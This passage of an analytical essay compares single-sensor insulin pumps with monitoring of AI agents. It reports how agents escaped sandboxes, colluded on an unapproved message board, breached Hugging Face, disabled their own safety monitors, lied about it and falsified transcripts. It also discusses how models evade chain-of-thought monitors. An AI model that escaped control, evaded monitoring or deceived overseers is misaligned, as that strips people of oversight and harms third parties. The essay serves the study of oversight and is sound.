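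An alert adult with a meter nearby can often manage this. Someone who is asleep may not, and a young child may be unable to explain the symptoms. By common estimates, a fifth to a quarter of adults with type 1 diabetes are less able to feel low glucose, so they may miss the first cue to use the labelled backup. A partner or parent can help, but a phone alert that repeats the sensor's reading gives them no independent information.

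### What OpenAI monitors

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. Its monitor can't be checked against anything like the laboratory glucose test, because somebody has to judge whether a series of actions was dangerous.

The AI company OpenAI described its monitoring in several documents in 2026. Some of its monitors read the agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Coverage changed quickly after a serious incident in July:

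| Date | What the reasoning monitors covered |
|---|---|
| Before the July incident | Many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests involved in the incident |
| 26 August | By rule, all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all other tool use by the stronger Astra-class models |
| 3 September | All external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools |
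| 18 November | Most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the third from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, and the last from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Dangerous actions outside this coverage count as misses, however good the monitor is.

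OpenAI presents the monitor as one of several safeguards. In the safety overview, it calls alignment, meaning training a model to act as people intend, its main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer. It also uses sandboxes, isolated computers that restrict what an agent can reach, and trains models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals mainly protect against people who misuse the model, not against an agent that exceeds its instructions by itself.

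### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. While looking for ways to pass the test, agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and said the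 agents they used were often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned fixes.

The reasoning monitors were not running on these tests. A conventional cybersecurity tool watching the research network raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Another team had noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

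So at least one automated check worked, and the human backup failed. The on-call staff received an alert and found its source, but no rule required them to stop the test.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The announcement was an independent cue, but it came after the harm, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

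### Agents act faster than people respond

The cybersecurity tool raised another alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The technical report gives the times:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security software |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
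| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The first attempt to stop the tests came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, the agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI has since set a stricter rule. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the agent to continue, unlike NASA's review of the Shuttle's robot arm.

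An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38. By 05:04, working credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. Staff alerted at 04:38 could have followed the new rule exactly and still been too late to prevent this.

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* puts the length of the attack at four and a half days, which would make the rate nearly three a minute if the count covers the whole period. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert and staff use their full 30 minutes, agents working at these rates could take between 120 and 220 actions before anyone has to pause them.

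People can respond in time if the monitor catches an early step. OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The live monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

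These results are encouraging but do not establish a miss rate. OpenAI had used what it learned from the July incident to improve its monitors' detection of similar behaviour, so the replay did not test them on unseen cases. Even on unseen cases, catching one incident out of one would show only that the miss rate is below 95%, with 95% confidence. Catching two out of two would lower that limit to 78%.

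OpenAI also plans to eventually make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend a monitor that can alert an on-call person and automatically pause a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and not the agents that employees or customers use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

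### Relying on what the model writes

A chain of thought can reveal an agent's intentions before it acts. In July, some agents wrote in their chains of thought that attacking another company was probably outside their task, and then continued. A monitor limited to network traffic would have missed that warning.

This information is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored.

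Fortune (2026) also reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language because of a change in the model's design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that earlier coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the extent of the change.

OpenAI's main reply is that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor that misses more also raises fewer flags, so the lower count alone could reflect worse detection rather than better behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence, including tests in which Astra respected security limits more often. Even if dangerous actions did halve, the number of unprotected events would stay the same if the miss rate doubled.

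### Several layers, but how many checks?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by human response. The first layer is activation probes, which look for patterns in the model's internal activity. The next three are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

The benefit of adding layers depends on how they are connected. Suppose three layers each catch 95% of dangerous actions, with independent misses. If any one of them can raise the alarm, together they miss about one action in 8,000. But if each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, all three have to catch the action, and together they miss 14%. Later layers in such a chain reduce false alarms but cannot catch what the first layer missed. Language models tend to share errors, so their misses are unlikely to be independent.

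Probes use a signal other than the written reasoning, which is an advantage if a model stops writing down its intentions. The conventional cybersecurity tool adds a third kind of signal. OpenAI therefore has more than one automated check on its own systems, but nobody outside the company can yet tell how much protection the extra checks add.

A customer may have fewer layers. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode for Codex, its coding agent, in which another model checks actions that need special permission before they happen and can block them or ask the user. In early experiments on samples from the July incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample. Blocking an action beforehand means no one has to rush to stop it, but a customer who leaves the mode off does not get that protection.

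### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor from a programmer's code and then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

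In either case, the monitor was not independent of the system it watched. An AI system that can change its monitor's settings can both cause a demand and disable the response to it. Disabling the monitor this way also creates a hidden failure. Part of the remedy is conventional. The monitor should be outside the agent's permissions, and a separate system should raise an alarm if the monitor's signal stops.

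The programmer in the second case asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor and got a false answer. An agent's transcript may not be independent evidence either, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. That helps investigators, but a person who has to act in time also needs a record that the agent did not produce, such as network logs.

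Sometimes the human backup is the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused internal access to it after failures that its earlier tests had not caught, then added a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, it judged everything the new safeguards missed to be of low severity. Pausing first is a sound design because the user has no time limit for deciding. But the user sees only what the monitor catches, and the people in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had not asked for.

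### How the two deployments compare

The table applies the shared conditions for accepting a single check, along with the test of a separate cue. The right-hand column describes OpenAI's agents as of November 2026.

| Question | Insulin delivery with one sensor | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a second automatic check? | No, for a wrong reading that looks believable | Yes in OpenAI's own systems; its independence is unknown |
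| Is the miss rate known? | Partly: laboratory comparisons measure accuracy, but the share of faulty sensors in use is unknown | No: real misses may go unnoticed |
| Is the possible harm limited? | Partly: each pump can harm one person, but that person can die | No clear limit for agents with wide access |
| Do failures reveal themselves? | Lost signals do; believable errors may not | Not reliably, as the October cases showed |
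| Is there a safe state? | Only briefly, because the user needs insulin | Often in training and tests; less often in real work |
| Is there enough time? | Usually for an alert adult; often not during sleep | Yes for slow attacks caught early; no for single fast actions |
| Does the person have a separate cue? | Yes, if they can feel symptoms and have a meter | Unproven, and absent if they rely on the agent's own account |
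| Is a second check impracticable? | Not shown: a second sensor is possible but adds cost and discomfort | No: OpenAI already uses several |

The case for relying on one sensor in insulin delivery depends on the person wearing it. It is reasonably strong for an alert adult who can feel low glucose and carries a meter. It is weaker for someone who does not feel symptoms, although that person may also gain the most from automatic alarms. Injecting insulin by hand has its own dangers, so a regulator has to compare the system with what people would otherwise use. Finger-prick tests at set times would restore some redundancy for users at higher risk, but would remove some of the convenience that leads people to wear the sensors.

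For AI agents, the answer depends on where they work. A training run can usually stop without hurting anyone, so a monitor that pauses it automatically could meet the safe-state condition. But the run must stop early, because the hazard can remain after it ends. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access with material left behind by earlier agents whose runs had ended. Responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

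The case for a single monitor is weaker when an agent does real work for a customer, because a sent payment or a deleted file may be impossible to recover. OpenAI relies more on alignment at that stage, but its evidence for alignment comes partly from the same kind of monitors. For actions that cannot be undone, a conventional limit on what the agent may do, or a delay before the action takes effect, would give protection that does not depend on reading the agent's reasoning correctly.

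Governments and developers have begun to propose common standards. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, these include testing safeguards by attacking them before relying on them, and routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. A gateway would give staff a record of that access from outside the agent, provided the agent could not change it.

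On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help show when a model has become more capable, but it does not measure how often a monitor misses problems. A threshold based on reliable monitoring would also need an agreed miss rate and test cases the developer had not used to build the monitor.
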